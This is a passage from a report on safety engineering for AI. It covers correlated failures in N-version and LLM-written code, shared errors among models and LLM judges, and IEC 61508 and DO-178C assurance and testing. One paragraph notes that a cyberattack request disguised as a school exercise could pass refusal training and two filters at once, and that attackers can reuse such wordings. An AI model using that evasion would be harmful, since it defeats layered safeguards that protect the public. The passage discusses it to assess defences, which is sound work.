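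### Why separate work does not give separate failures

Eckhardt and Lee published a mathematical explanation in 1985. Some inputs are harder than others. For each input x, let θ(x) be the probability that a program written by a randomly chosen team will fail on it. The average of θ over the operational profile, the mix of inputs that occur in use, is the failure probability of a typical program. If two teams work without any contact, the chance that both programs fail on a particular input is θ(x) × θ(x). Averaging this over all inputs gives

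probability that both fail = (average of θ)² + variance of θ.

The variance measures how much difficulty differs between inputs. It is zero only if all inputs are equally hard. Otherwise it is positive, and the programs fail together more often than independence predicts.

The effect can be large. Suppose every team's program handles 99% of inputs correctly, and each program independently has an even chance of failing on any input in the remaining 1%. Each program then fails on 5 in 1,000 inputs, like the shutdown channels. Two programs fail together on 0.01 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.0025 of inputs, or 2.5 in 1,000. This is a hundred times the 2.5 in 100,000 expected if their failures were independent across all inputs. The language model whose dangerous answers were concentrated on 1% of questions was a more extreme case of this effect.

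Littlewood and Miller extended the model in 1989 to teams that use different methods. If what is hard for method A is not hard for method B, the variance gives way to a covariance:

probability that both fail = (average of θ for A) × (average of θ for B) + covariance of the two.

A covariance can be negative. If the 1% of inputs that are hard for method A are all easy for method B, the two programs never fail together, which is better than independence. Bishop and his colleagues found negative covariance between individual faults in a European project on nuclear reactor software. They switched faults on one pair at a time and measured how often both programs failed. Some pairs caused joint failures far more often than chance would predict, and others far less often. In some of the pairs with fewer joint failures, one program could only wrongly output 1 and the other could only wrongly output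 0, so they could not both be wrong at once.

Designers can therefore hope to choose methods whose weaknesses do not overlap, but they can't assume they have succeeded. To check, they would need to know which inputs are hard for each method, and if they knew that, they would usually fix the method's failures on those inputs.

### The same experiment with AI programmers

AI coding agents write and test programs with little human help, which makes extra versions easy to produce. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the launch experiment with these agents. Combining 23 models with three programming languages gave 69 attempts, and 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests. On a million random inputs, 27 of the 48 programs never failed. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if their failures were independent.

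Most of the shared failures came from one geometric mistake. The specification required programs to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but when the points lie nearly in a line, a much smaller circle can contain them. Agents from different companies made this mistake in all three languages. Twenty-one programs failed at least once, and in 121 of the 210 possible pairs of these programs, both failed on exactly the same inputs.

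Voting still reduced failures, from an average of 387 inputs for a single program to 131 for a trio. About 68% of all possible trios never failed, compared with 56% of single programs. One program with 10,469 failures raised the single-program average considerably, and any two sound partners could outvote it. If the failures had been independent, the average trio would have failed on fewer than one input in the million, so voting achieved only part of the possible benefit.

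*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) reports a broader experiment with a similar result. Twelve models wrote programs for 224 problems in five languages, and the researchers discarded programs that failed a few basic tests. Voting among five of the remaining programs raised the share of fully correct results from 88% to 91%, which is 44% of the gain that independence would have given. When all five programs came from one model, voting achieved only 24% of the gain expected under independence. Asking a model for unconventional solutions made almost no difference. Failures coincided more strongly on edge cases, such as inputs of the maximum size, and edge cases often matter most for safety.

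### Correlated errors between AI models

Learned components from different companies may fail together because their developers train on much of the same public text, which can give the models the same gaps and errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared multiple-choice answers from over 350 models. On one leaderboard of 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected from random choice. On another, with 349 models and more options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%.

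Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company were more alike, and that more accurate models shared more of their errors even when they came from different companies. Nogueira and colleagues found roughly the opposite for code, where stronger models' failures overlapped less with those of other models. But Kim and colleagues counted identical wrong answers, while Nogueira and colleagues counted failures on the same test. It is therefore unclear whether models' errors will become more alike as the models improve, although better models will make fewer of them.

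Companies often use panels of language models to judge the output of other models. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine judges from seven model families on whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39, on a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. A standard formula converts this into a number of independent votes:

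9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2.

With that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only about 2.6 independent votes. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, and its best member was right 71.8% of the time.

Some of those errors are debatable. Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer and deliberately included many items on which people disagreed, so a judge that sided with a large minority was counted as wrong. Kohli's calculation allowed for differences in difficulty, which explained only a small part of the shortfall, but an error here is still less clear-cut than a valve's failure to close.

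*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a similar result for legal questions with fixed answers. The models that missed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of questions, but the majority often outvoted it.

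Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula that links these correlations to the arithmetic of layers. For two components with the same error rate p and a correlation ρ between their errors, it becomes

probability that both fail = p² + ρp(1 − p).

With a correlation of 0.1, this gives almost exactly the same result as a beta factor of 10%. The researchers compared 15 openly available models on true and false statements, using simple classifiers that read a verdict from each model's internal activity. The average correlation was 0.36 for two models of the same family and 0.26 for models of different families. Applied to two channels that each fail on 5 in 1,000 demands, these correlations would have the following effect:

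| Assumption about the two channels | Both fail on | Improvement over one channel |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 2.5 in 100,000 | 200 times |
| Beta factor of 10% | 5 in 10,000 | About 10 times |
| Correlation of 0.26 | 1.3 in 1,000 | About 4 times |
| Correlation of 0.36 | 1.8 in 1,000 | About 3 times |
| All failures shared | 5 in 1,000 | None |

The last rows are only an illustration, because the models in the experiment erred far more often than 5 times in 1,000, and nobody knows whether the correlation would be the same at such low rates. They do show that a moderate correlation removes most of the expected benefit. Choosing models from different families also helped less than the correlations suggest. Two models from the same family both accepted 9.8% of the false statements, compared with 8.9% for two models from different families. With another type of classifier, mixed-family pairs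 did slightly worse than same-family pairs. Each model's accuracy mattered at least as much as its family.

Correlations between pairs can also understate the risk that a larger group will fail together. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) measured how often all of 67 leading models were wrong at once. On open-ended mathematics and coding questions, this happened 2.5 to 8.3 times as often as the pairwise correlations implied. No method of choosing among the models' answers can help when all of them are wrong.

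Engineers can detect some shared errors without knowing the right answers. Gorbett and colleagues give both models a statement and its opposite, for example that 61 is smaller than 72 and that 61 is larger than 72. If both models label both statements true, they have made an error together. The frequency of such cases gives a minimum for the shared error rate, which a company could track on its own data. This method misses every case in which both models confidently label the false statement true and the true one false, so finding no shared errors does not prove that the models fail independently.

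### Whether AI safety measures are separate layers

Developers of general-purpose models also rely on layers. They may train a model to refuse dangerous requests, screen requests with one filter and screen answers with another. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) examines whether layering would protect against failures of alignment techniques, the methods developers use to make AI systems behave as intended. It compares seven techniques against seven failure modes, the conditions under which a technique may well fail to provide safety. If all the techniques had the same failure modes, using several would give no more protection than using one.

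Suppose the refusal training and the two filters each let through 1 in 10 requests for help with a cyberattack. A LOPA would multiply these rates to get an overall rate of 1 in 1,000. But a developer may well build the filters from the same model that answers the requests. A request disguised as a school exercise could then get past all three for the same reason.

Attackers make the problem worse because they choose the inputs. The models of coincident failure average over the inputs that occur in normal use, but an attacker who finds a wording that passes all three layers can reuse and share it. For that wording, the combined PFD may be close to 1, even if the average in testing was low.

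A layer that depends on something other than the wording of a request would be harder to defeat by rephrasing. For example, a developer could give the riskiest capabilities only to customers whose identity it has checked. Identity checks fail too, but mostly because of forged documents or stolen accounts. Bloomfield and Rushby found little of this thinking in the corporate and national AI safety frameworks they examined in 2024. They compare the mitigation in those frameworks, which consisted of adjusting the model itself, to a fox guarding a henhouse.

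### What diversity is still worth

A second layer can still help despite these results. Bloomfield and Rushby have little doubt that diversity increases reliability overall, but they say nobody can tell by how much, or show that it helps in a particular system. The measured gains vary widely. The NASA experiment found a fourfold improvement, while Bishop reports a factor of about 13 for trios of flight-control programs whose developers had worked to a better specification and tested more thoroughly. Gains also varied within the NASA experiment. Most trios masked every failure, but the worst tenth improved on a single program by 20% or less, and a designer who builds one trio does not know which kind it is.

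In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli point out that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at the very low failure rates the strictest targets require. They also think the subjective arguments for independence are too weak for engineers to take it for granted.

Even without evidence about dependence, a designer can rely on the fact that two channels cannot fail together more often than the better one fails alone. For the two shutdown channels, this guarantees only the original 5 in 1,000, so the designer could install the second channel and claim no numerical credit for it. That is probably too cautious for hardware, where experience supports a beta factor well below 100%. For two neural networks trained on similar images, it seems a sensible starting point until someone has measured how often they miss the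 same people.

The way the channels are combined also matters. The 15 models in the Colombian test did badly because a majority could overrule a correct answer. A shutdown system can instead act whenever any channel detects danger. It then fails dangerously only if every channel misses the danger, and in that test the 15 models were all wrong together on just 1.6% of the questions. However, one mistaken channel can stop the plant with a false alarm. This may be acceptable for a robot arm that can restart within seconds, but much less so for an aircraft in flight.

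Bishop also finds that diversity works best when each program is already good. If each program has a 50% chance of being free of faults, and all faulty programs fail in the same way, then three such programs also have a 50% chance of a fault-free majority, so the extra programs add nothing. If each program has a 90% chance, the chance of a fault-free majority rises to 97%.

The extra programs can at least help their developers find faults. In a rerun of the reactor project, the researchers fed the same inputs to all the versions and investigated every disagreement, which revealed 31 of the 33 known faults. Comparing versions to find faults does not depend on independence in the way a failure-rate claim does, but it misses any mistake that all the versions share.

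The greatest benefit probably comes from layers that do different things. If a specification is wrong, every program written to it will be wrong, so Bishop suggests that a second protective system with a different function may be a better investment than a second program. Canada's CANDU nuclear reactors have two different computer systems that trigger separate shutdown mechanisms. The relief valve on the pressure vessel has no software and responds directly to the force on its spring, so no flaw in the shutdown program can disable it. For the robot arm, a pressure-sensitive mat around the machine would serve the same purpose. The mat may wear out or someone may step over it, but it does not depend on whether a camera network was trained on enough pictures of people in dark clothing.

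## How a level sets the evidence required of software

The shutdown function that protects the pressure vessel must meet SIL 2 and may fail on at most 5 in 1,000 demands. Engineers can calculate how much of this allowance the relays and the valve use up, but they have no failure rate for the controller's program, because its developers cannot count the flaws they have missed.

As the level rises, developers have to write a more precise specification, run more kinds of test, and have people who did not write the program check more of their work. Each extra step should catch some mistakes that the others missed, so a program for SIL 3 should contain fewer flaws than one for SIL 1.

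### Technique tables and systematic capability

Part 3 of IEC 61508 covers software. The 2010 edition, still in force, has 19 tables that grade techniques at each SIL. Developers who leave out a "highly recommended" technique must explain why and get the assessor's agreement. They must also justify to the assessor any use of a technique marked "not recommended". A "recommended" grade is weaker than "highly recommended", and a dash means that IEC takes no position.

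Static analysis, in which a tool searches a program for errors without running it, is recommended at SIL 1 and highly recommended from SIL 2 upwards. A formal proof is a mathematical demonstration that a program meets its specification. IEC takes no position on it at SIL 1, recommends it at SIL 2 and SIL 3, and highly recommends it at SIL 4. Many rows offer alternatives, so two teams can satisfy the same level with different techniques.

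This work gives the program its own grade, called systematic capability (SC), which runs from 1 to 4. SC 2 means the developers worked strictly enough for the program to serve in a SIL 2 function, provided the buyer follows its safety manual. A supplier who advertises a "level 2 switch" probably means a switch with SC 2. A plant could install that switch and still fall short of SIL 2, for instance by inspecting the valve too rarely. The British Standards Institution's page for the 2025 draft of the next edition, *BS EN IEC 61508-3 ED3*, describes the techniques as "graded against the required systematic capability".

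Two sufficiently independent components with SC 2 can together reach SC 3, but IEC lets designers gain only one step this way. The level also affects who may assess the finished work. An independent person is enough at SIL 1, while SIL 4 requires an independent organisation. IEC's third edition adds independence requirements for other assurance activities and more detailed requirements on people's competence.

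### Objectives and independent checks in aviation

DO-178C, the aviation software standard, lists objectives instead of techniques. Developers must show that they have met each objective, for example that the source code matches the detailed requirements, but they may choose how. The level determines how many objectives apply and how many of them need a check by someone other than the author.

| Level | Objectives | Objectives that need an independent check | Required structural coverage |
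|---|---|---|---|
| A | 71 | 30 | Every condition shown to matter |
| B | 69 | 18 | Every decision |
| C | 62 | 5 | Every statement |
| D | 26 | 2 | None |

At level D, the developers must show that the program meets its high-level requirements, but nobody has to review the source code. Level C adds 36 objectives, including detailed requirements for the parts of the program and a review of the code against them. Level B adds seven, mostly about whether the requirements and code are testable and suit the computer the program will run on. Level A adds only two, but the number of independent checks rises from 18 to 30, so much of the difference between levels A and B is in who does the checking.

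### Test coverage from one level to the next

Structural coverage measures how much of a program the tests have exercised. Suppose a routine in the vessel's controller must close the feed pipe if either of two pressure sensors reads high, or if an operator presses an emergency button. Testers can satisfy the weakest measure, entry-point coverage, by calling the routine once. Statement coverage requires running every instruction, so they need a test in which the feed closes, such as one with both sensors reading high. Branch coverage also requires a test in which the feed stays open, with neither sensor reading high and the button not pressed.

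The strictest coverage measure, modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), requires tests showing that each condition can change the outcome by itself. If software must respond when either of two sensors reads high or a button is pressed, four tests are enough: one with no condition true, and one with each of the three conditions true alone. Ten conditions would need at least 11 tests, compared with 1,024 to test every combination.

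Suppose the programmer typed "and" where the specification has "or", so that the feed closes only when both sensors read high. The tests chosen for statement and branch coverage would pass, but a test with only one sensor high would reveal the mistake. The mistake matters because one broken sensor would disable the automatic protection.

All three of the main standards increase coverage with the level, in the same order:

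| Coverage | IEC 61508 highly recommends it from | ISO 26262 highly recommends it from | DO-178C requires it from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry points | SIL 1 | – | – |
| Statements | SIL 2 | ASIL A | Level C |
| Branches or decisions | SIL 3 | ASIL B | Level B |
| MC/DC | SIL 4 | ASIL D | Level A |

Tests with full coverage can still miss serious flaws. Testers could run every statement in the vessel's two tasks without hitting the few millionths of a second in which the race condition occurs. If the specification omits a requirement, there may be no code for it that tests could cover. Bloomfield and Rushby separate a measured claim, such as "we performed MC/DC testing and found no errors", from the useful claim developers want to draw from it, such as "the program has no unreachable code". They expect developers to cite the theory that connects the two.

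### Whether strict development makes software more reliable

The best evidence in favour comes from aircraft. Bloomfield and Rushby report that no accident of a modern aircraft has resulted from a failure of verification, in which developers check that the design and code meet the safety requirements. Developers use fairly elementary methods, mainly code review, static analysis and testing, with very little formal proof. These methods are slow and expensive, but the industry knows how to use them.

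Bloomfield and Rushby attribute all the failures to the requirements, and to the hazard analysis and organisations behind them. Their example is the Boeing 737 MAX, which crashed in 2018 and 2019. Its MCAS software pushed the nose down because a single faulty sensor indicated that the nose was too high, and the developers had not dealt with the hazard of such a fault. Software that correctly implements a dangerous requirement is still dangerous. The HSE's study of control-system incidents similarly found that the specification was the most common primary cause.

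The aircraft record is impressive, but it doesn't isolate the effect of strict development, because no airline has flown a comparison fleet with level D software in its flight controls. Backup channels and pilots have probably also kept some coding errors from causing accidents. Nor does the record show which steps matter. MC/DC may be essential, or independent reviewers might have found the same mistakes without it. It is also not always obvious whether to attribute a failure to a bad requirement or to a check that the developers should have made but missed.

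Critics of SILs such as Redmill and Bishop mostly object to the failure rates that IEC pairs with strict development. The program that Bishop found to miss its target was developed to the lowest level, so it is weak evidence of how far a SIL 4 program would fall short. But the aircraft record supports strict development without supporting those particular failure rates, because RTCA never assigned a failure rate to level A software.

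A level can also be wrong from the start. If engineers misjudge a hazard, developers may do everything the level requires and still do too little. Bloomfield and Rushby consider complacency and confirmation bias the primary hazards in assurance. A completed table of techniques could encourage both, because a team that has satisfied every SIL 3 row may stop asking whether the requirement was right.

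### The same techniques on a trained network

The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024) is the Indian edition of ISO/IEC TR 5469, an international technical report. One annex applies the tables of techniques in IEC 61508, row by row, to AI that can in principle comply with existing safety standards. It separates the trained model from code that stays the same whatever the network is for, such as a library of mathematical routines. Nearly every technique works on the library. Many also work on the model, including black-box testing, in which testers look only at inputs and outputs. Techniques that depend on looking inside a program work much less well on the model.

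In code review, for example, a reviewer can find the pressure limit in the vessel's program, but no single weight in the camera network that stops the robot arm stands for a person's arm or a dark jacket. The annex rates coding standards as applicable to the library but "very difficult" for the model. Checking the training program and a sample of the labels may still reveal errors, but it doesn't show what the network has learned.

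Coverage fails in a more misleading way, because a single test of a simple network could achieve the coverage that IEC highly recommends at SIL 4. The network's program consists mostly of loops that multiply inputs by weights and add the results. A typical decision in it is "if this sum is negative, output zero". One photograph produces thousands of sums, some positive and some negative, so it might well exercise every statement and both sides of every branch. Because each decision has only one condition, that photograph would then achieve full MC/DC as well. The annex warns that coverage is less informative here than for traditional code, and that adequate coverage of the possible inputs can be difficult to achieve.

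Testers could instead treat each of the network's units as a branch and record whether it is switched on. Switching each unit on and off at least once would be fairly easy, but 1,000 units have 2¹⁰⁰⁰ conceivable combinations of on and off, and a dangerous mistake may depend on one that no test has produced.

Static analysis tools look for suspicious paths through a program, but a simple network follows nearly the same path for every image. Formal proof is possible for parts of an AI application but, according to the annex, hardly possible for the whole because there is so much code. Engineers may be able to prove something narrower, for example that no change below a certain size to a given image will alter the network's answer. Such a proof covers only that image and small changes to it, and the original answer could still be wrong.

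Engineers trace each safety requirement to a part of the design, then to the code and the tests, to see whether anything is missing. The annex gives the example of detecting all pedestrians, where it is unclear how anyone could define every case, such as a person in a wheelchair. It describes a partial solution from existing standards for safety sensors, which break person detection down into measurable functions. For instance, a certain number of pixels must return a value within a set tolerance, whatever technology produces it. Engineers can trace such a requirement to a test of the camera system, but not to the particular weights that satisfy it.

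Changing a neural network can also require more retesting than changing conventional code. When programmers correct one routine, they can work out which other routines depend on it and retest only those. Retraining a network to recognise wheelchairs may alter weights that also help it recognise children, so the developers may have to repeat all their tests. The annex advises them to plan for this from the start, with a protocol for changing the model.

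The annex's division between model and library does not suit every system. Ladkin (2024), in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*, gives the example of a modified F-15 fighter on which NASA tested adaptive control. A neural network helped determine the commands to the control surfaces and could adapt during flight. According to the technical report, the algorithm that consults a model contains little knowledge of the application, so engineers can often handle it with existing safety principles. Ladkin replies that an adaptive controller contains all of that knowledge because it controls the aircraft. More generally, he finds that the IEC 61508 techniques do not handle "black box" software, whose internal workings are hard to analyse.

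### IEC's advice against AI

One row of the IEC 61508 tables concerns AI directly. *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act* (Sovrano and Masetti, 2022) points out that the standard marks AI as not recommended at SIL 2 and above, and gives as reasons that AI may make it harder to show that software is correct, simple, predictable, testable and free of design faults. The standard takes no position on AI at SIL 1, according to *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, a blog post by the chip manufacturer Analog Devices.

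They conclude that the standard practically forbids AI in many critical infrastructures, and that the related standards for railways, process plants and machinery are just as rigid. ISO 26262 was the only safety standard they knew of that allowed AI, and only because it didn't mention AI. This omission doesn't make its techniques suitable for AI, since it relies on much the same reviews, analysis and coverage.

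A developer may use a technique that IEC does not recommend if the assessor accepts the reasons, so "forbids" is too strong. The row is also narrower than its critics sometimes suggest. Its full title is "Artificial intelligence – fault correction", and it covers software that helps a running system predict faults and respond to them. Part 7 of the standard describes such software as using rules that engineers can derive from the specification. Such software is closer to the expert systems of the 1980s than to a network that finds people in images.

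Ladkin notes that engineers can mostly verify rule-based AI with standard techniques, but cannot verify machine learning this way. The 2010 advice therefore seems to have been written with rule-based AI in mind. Its concerns about predictability and testing apply at least as strongly to a frozen network that only detects people, though a manufacturer could argue that such a network falls outside the row.

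According to the technical report, the row was under review in 2024. A year later, the drafts of the third edition were still inconsistent on the classes of AI technology. Part 1 attached extra requirements to class II, but BSI's text for Part 3 listed classes II and III without them. IEC registered the final draft of Part 3 on 1 June 2026, and the vote on it has since closed. The main changes that IEC (2026) lists for Part 3 include new requirements on regression testing and software tools, but no change to the AI row. The 2010 advice applies until the new edition is published.

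### How a model learns and what it learns

*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) gives a deeper reason why strict development cannot serve the same purpose for AI. Safety engineers call the use of increasingly rigorous techniques to meet a SIL "production excellence", and Khlaaf cites IEC 61508, DO-178C and ISO 26262 as standards that set out its criteria.

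Many of those techniques do not transfer to machine learning, and in 2023 equivalents were missing or unfinished. Khlaaf argues that better techniques would not be enough, because production excellence assumes that developers determine what a system does by how they design and build it. But the design of a machine-learning model determines "only how it learns, but not what it will learn".

Two teams could train networks to tell bears from dogs using the same design and the same error-free code. If only one team's bear pictures all have snow in the background, its network may rely on the snow when the other team's does not. An assessor who examined only the design and the code would give both teams the same grade.

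Ordinary programs also do things their developers never intended, so strict development has never fully determined behaviour. But a reviewer can trace a requirement from the specification into ordinary code, which isn't possible for most of what a network learns. Khlaaf's argument therefore shows that strict coding should count for much less as evidence about a learned component, though not that it is useless. She wants developers to keep applying it to the surrounding software, and cites a case in which a coding error that produced an invalid number ("not a number") led to uncontrolled acceleration.

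Khlaaf's own proposal starts with how the system will be used. Developers of automated vehicles define an operational design domain, which describes the conditions in which the vehicle should work properly. A car that is safe on a motorway in clear weather may not be safe in a city or in snow. She would extend this practice to other AI systems, including general-purpose models, with a separate risk assessment for each intended use. The description would cover the application, the people involved, the interfaces and other points where harm or attack could enter, the groups protected by discrimination law, and the organisation's assets.

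For a model that suggests drug doses, the domain might be adult patients on one hospital ward, with a nurse who enters the weight and a pharmacist who approves each dose. Engineers could then ask what happens if the nurse enters pounds instead of kilograms, or if the pharmacist is busy and approves everything. Khlaaf compares such specific assessments with aviation, where regulators certify a particular aircraft design and have no procedure for a "generic" vehicle.

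She also separates what a system should do from what it must not do. For example, an automated car should move into the correct lane before a turn. A safety requirement derived from this is that the car must not cross a lane boundary if that would force another road user, travelling at a legal speed, to brake, accelerate or corner at more than 2 metres per second squared. Engineers can test this requirement on the whole vehicle without knowing what the network has learned.

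An operating domain helps engineers choose a level, but it does not show that the network meets that level's requirements. Khlaaf's paper does not cover how to estimate the likelihood of a hazard, which she regards as an open problem for AI. The domain also has to match what users do. If the hospital's model is available through an ordinary chat window, someone will probably ask it about a child.

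### Strictness in data, training and evaluation

One reply to Khlaaf is that if the data determine what a model learns, developers can be strict about the data. Khlaaf agrees in part, since she wants formal methods to extend to data lineage, the record of where data came from and what happened to them. The Institution of Engineering and Technology, a British professional body, takes a similar view in *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024). It accepts that AI methods differ greatly from those in safety standards, and asks developers to meet the standards' principles through alternative techniques, such as controlling versions of the data as strictly as versions of the code. Aviation regulators are developing their own form of this approach, called learning assurance.

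Another annex in the Bureau of Indian Standards text gives an idea of what graded strictness might look like. Its measures come in three steps, which the annex does not match to SILs:

| Requirements | Coverage of the data | Robustness of the model |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Examples of every major risk factor, and of serious combinations | Routine precautions, such as repeating the training with different parts of the data held back for testing |
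| Middle | In principle, every pair of values of the relevant risk factors | Training and tests with inputs altered to cause mistakes |
| High | A standard set for each risk, such as every combination of three values | Calculation of how far an input can change without changing the answer |

Suppose the engineers of the robot-arm camera list five kinds of clothing, five postures, four distances, four lighting conditions and three degrees of concealment behind other objects. These give 5 × 5 × 4 × 4 × 3 = 1,200 combinations. The engineers need only 25 well-chosen combinations to include every pair of values at least once, because the two longest lists form 25 pairs. They need at least 100 to include every combination of three values. In practice they would collect many images for each combination. Moving from pairs to triples makes data coverage stricter, roughly as moving from statement coverage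 to MC/DC does for code.

Data labels can be checked independently too. In the technical report's example of a data specification for a car's camera, two people independently mark the lane boundaries in each image, and a third person marks a random 10% again. Their disagreements would show where the labels are unreliable.

These measures address only the risk factors that somebody listed. If the engineers left out reflective floors, they could cover every pair and triple of listed factors and still train a network that fails on a wet floor. An omitted requirement causes the same problem in ordinary software, but programmers rarely add behaviour that nobody asked for, whereas training can, as it did with the snow.

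Strict work on data also lacks the long service record that supports strict work on aircraft code. Nobody can yet use decades of operation to argue that covering every pair of risk factors, for example, was enough for a SIL 2 function. The technical report describes robustness in machine learning as "currently a difficult problem". Bloomfield and Rushby think that random testing, robustness checks and attempts to provoke bad behaviour give very low confidence when developers do not understand in detail how a system works. They add that developers cannot reach the reliability of a critical system just by trying harder with everyday methods.

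For general-purpose models, even the measures in the table would be hard to apply. A company can pay two people to label every image from one factory, but not to check most of the text on the public internet. It could be much stricter about the smaller sets of examples it uses later in training, and about tests for a particular use, such as the hospital's drug doses. But the network would still contain what it had learned from the unchecked text, and the hospital would have to rely mainly on tests to find out whether this affected the doses.

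## Whether testing can show that a failure-rate target is met

A hospital can count how often a model gets drug doses wrong, even if it can't inspect what the model has learned about them. The makers of the robot-arm camera can likewise count its errors on pictures of people. To compare these counts with a failure-rate target, they have to assume that errors occur at a steady rate, and it isn't obvious that a fixed flaw can produce errors that way.

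### How a fixed flaw can have a failure rate

Suppose the gap in which the vessel's controller can lose the "open the valve" flag lasts five millionths of a second and recurs every second. If the pressure is equally likely to cross the limit at any moment, the chance that it does so inside the gap is five in a million. The flaw is always present, but when the plant triggers it is a matter of chance. In a plant where a pump starts on the same clock tick as the self-test, the pressure might cross the limit inside the gap every time, or never. The failure rate therefore depends on the plant's operating conditions as well as the program.

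Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues (2022) apply this reasoning to learned components in *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety*. They propose estimating how often the systematic faults that remain after development will become active and counting this against the target, because these faults also add to the failure rate of the whole safety function. They acknowledge that existing standards use numerical targets only for random faults. They consider their approach especially reasonable for learned components, because faults very probably remain in them and there are good ways to estimate the effects.

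The component's target comes from the target for the whole function, and engineers can derive it with a fault tree, a diagram of the combinations of failures that would defeat the function. In Kläs and colleagues' example, a car must stop at stop signs, and a network reports whether a camera image contains one. The network fails dangerously when it misses a sign without warning that it may be wrong. It may do this on at most 2 in 1,000 images, and the developers want 99.99% confidence that it meets this limit. If they test it on 100,000 images of stop signs, it must fail this way on fewer than 149. The allowance is below 200, which would be 2 in 1,000, because a network slightly worse than the target could have fewer than 200 failures by luck.

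Kläs and colleagues would also require developers to remove faults as far as is reasonably practicable, so a developer whose system had a good test score would still have to correct a fault that is easy to fix.

Braband and Schäbe (2020), in *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence*, go further and count the AI's errors towards the allowed rate of random failures. They point out that many AI models are statistical models. Developers estimate such a model's parameters from a sample of data, so some of its decisions will be wrong. In their view, an AI system can meet IEC 61508's demand for predictable behaviour only in a statistical sense.

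Their worked example is a system that sorts objects into "left" and "right" by comparing one measurement with a threshold. It learns the average and spread of each group from samples. The assessor calculates the error probability using pessimistic values for both, then adds the chance that those values were not pessimistic enough. A SIL 1 function may fail on up to 1 in 10 demands. Braband and Schäbe give half of this to the hardware and half to the AI:

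0.05 = α + 2γ

Here α is the calculated error probability, and γ is the chance, taken separately for the average and the spread, that the true value lies beyond its pessimistic value. Setting α to 0.025 and γ to 0.0125 uses up the AI's half. At SIL 4 that half would be 0.00005, so the assessor would need more than 99.997% confidence in each value. The calculation assumes that the measurements follow a bell curve, which Braband and Schäbe say developers would have to justify in practice.

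RTCA's DO-178C takes the opposite position. According to a passage that Lohn quotes, engineers can't put a number on the chance of a software error "in the same way as for random hardware failures". This caution is reasonable, because engineers can learn little about a new program from earlier ones, and fixing a fault found in testing creates a different program. But testers can directly measure how often an error, known or unknown, takes effect, which is a different quantity from the chance that the program contains an error.

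The budget for random failures still seems the wrong place for AI errors. Engineers use random failure rates to decide how much a duplicate part will help and how often to inspect it. Two copies of a network that receive the same image will make the same error, and an annual inspection won't restore a network the way it restores a worn valve. Engineers can add the network's failure probability to the hardware's in one channel, but they can't multiply it across channels. Giving the component its own target, as Kläs and colleagues do, makes this mistake less likely.

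### How many tests without a failure

If a component fails on a fraction p of demands, and the demands are independent, it will pass n demands in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. A component that fails on exactly 1 in 1,000 demands has a 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ chance of passing 3,000, which is just under 5%. If a component passes all 3,000, either it is better than 1 in 1,000 or the testers have seen a run of luck that happens less than once in twenty such trials. Statisticians call this 95% confidence. For any target,

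(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − p), or about 3 ÷ p.

The same reasoning gives about 3 ÷ λ hours for a function that works continuously and fails λ times an hour. To show no more than one failure in a billion hours, testers need about 3 billion hours without a failure. The following table gives the least testing that would support each level, at the lenient end of its band:

| Target | Failure-free demands (rarely needed functions) | Failure-free hours (continuous functions) | Time for 100 units running day and night |
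|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 29 | 300,000 | 4 months |
| SIL 2 | 299 | 3 million | 3.4 years |
| SIL 3 | 2,995 | 30 million | 34 years |
| SIL 4 | 29,956 | 300 million | 340 years |
| Catastrophic failure condition in aviation | – | 3 billion | 3,400 years |

The pressure vessel's shutdown function is allowed to fail on at most 5 in 1,000 demands. If the relays and valve take up four-fifths of that allowance, the controller's program can fail on at most 1 in 1,000, and showing this takes 3,000 demands without a failure. Overpressure happens only once in ten years, so engineers would test the controller with simulated sensor readings. At one simulated demand a minute, the test would take 50 hours.

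A component that only just meets the target will probably fail such a test. A component with a true PFD of 1 in 2,000, half the limit, has a 22% chance of handling 3,000 demands without a failure, and one with a PFD of 1 in 10,000 has a 74% chance. Testers who see one failure can continue, but they then need about 4,700 demands in total, with no second failure, to make the same claim.

Braband and Schäbe give figures for developers who want to rely on a service record instead of a test: 3 million failure-free hours for SIL 1 and 300 million for SIL 4. These figures correspond to different ends of the two bands. At 95% confidence, 300 million hours support a rate of one failure in 100 million hours, the lenient end of SIL 4. But 3 million hours support a rate of one in a million, the strict end of SIL 1, and 300,000 hours would be enough for the lenient end. Compared at the same end of each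 band, SIL 4 needs 1,000 times as much evidence as SIL 1, not the 100 times implied by the published figures. Braband and Schäbe say that even their totals are hard to accumulate, so the assessor has to analyse the model itself.

### Why the strictest targets are out of reach

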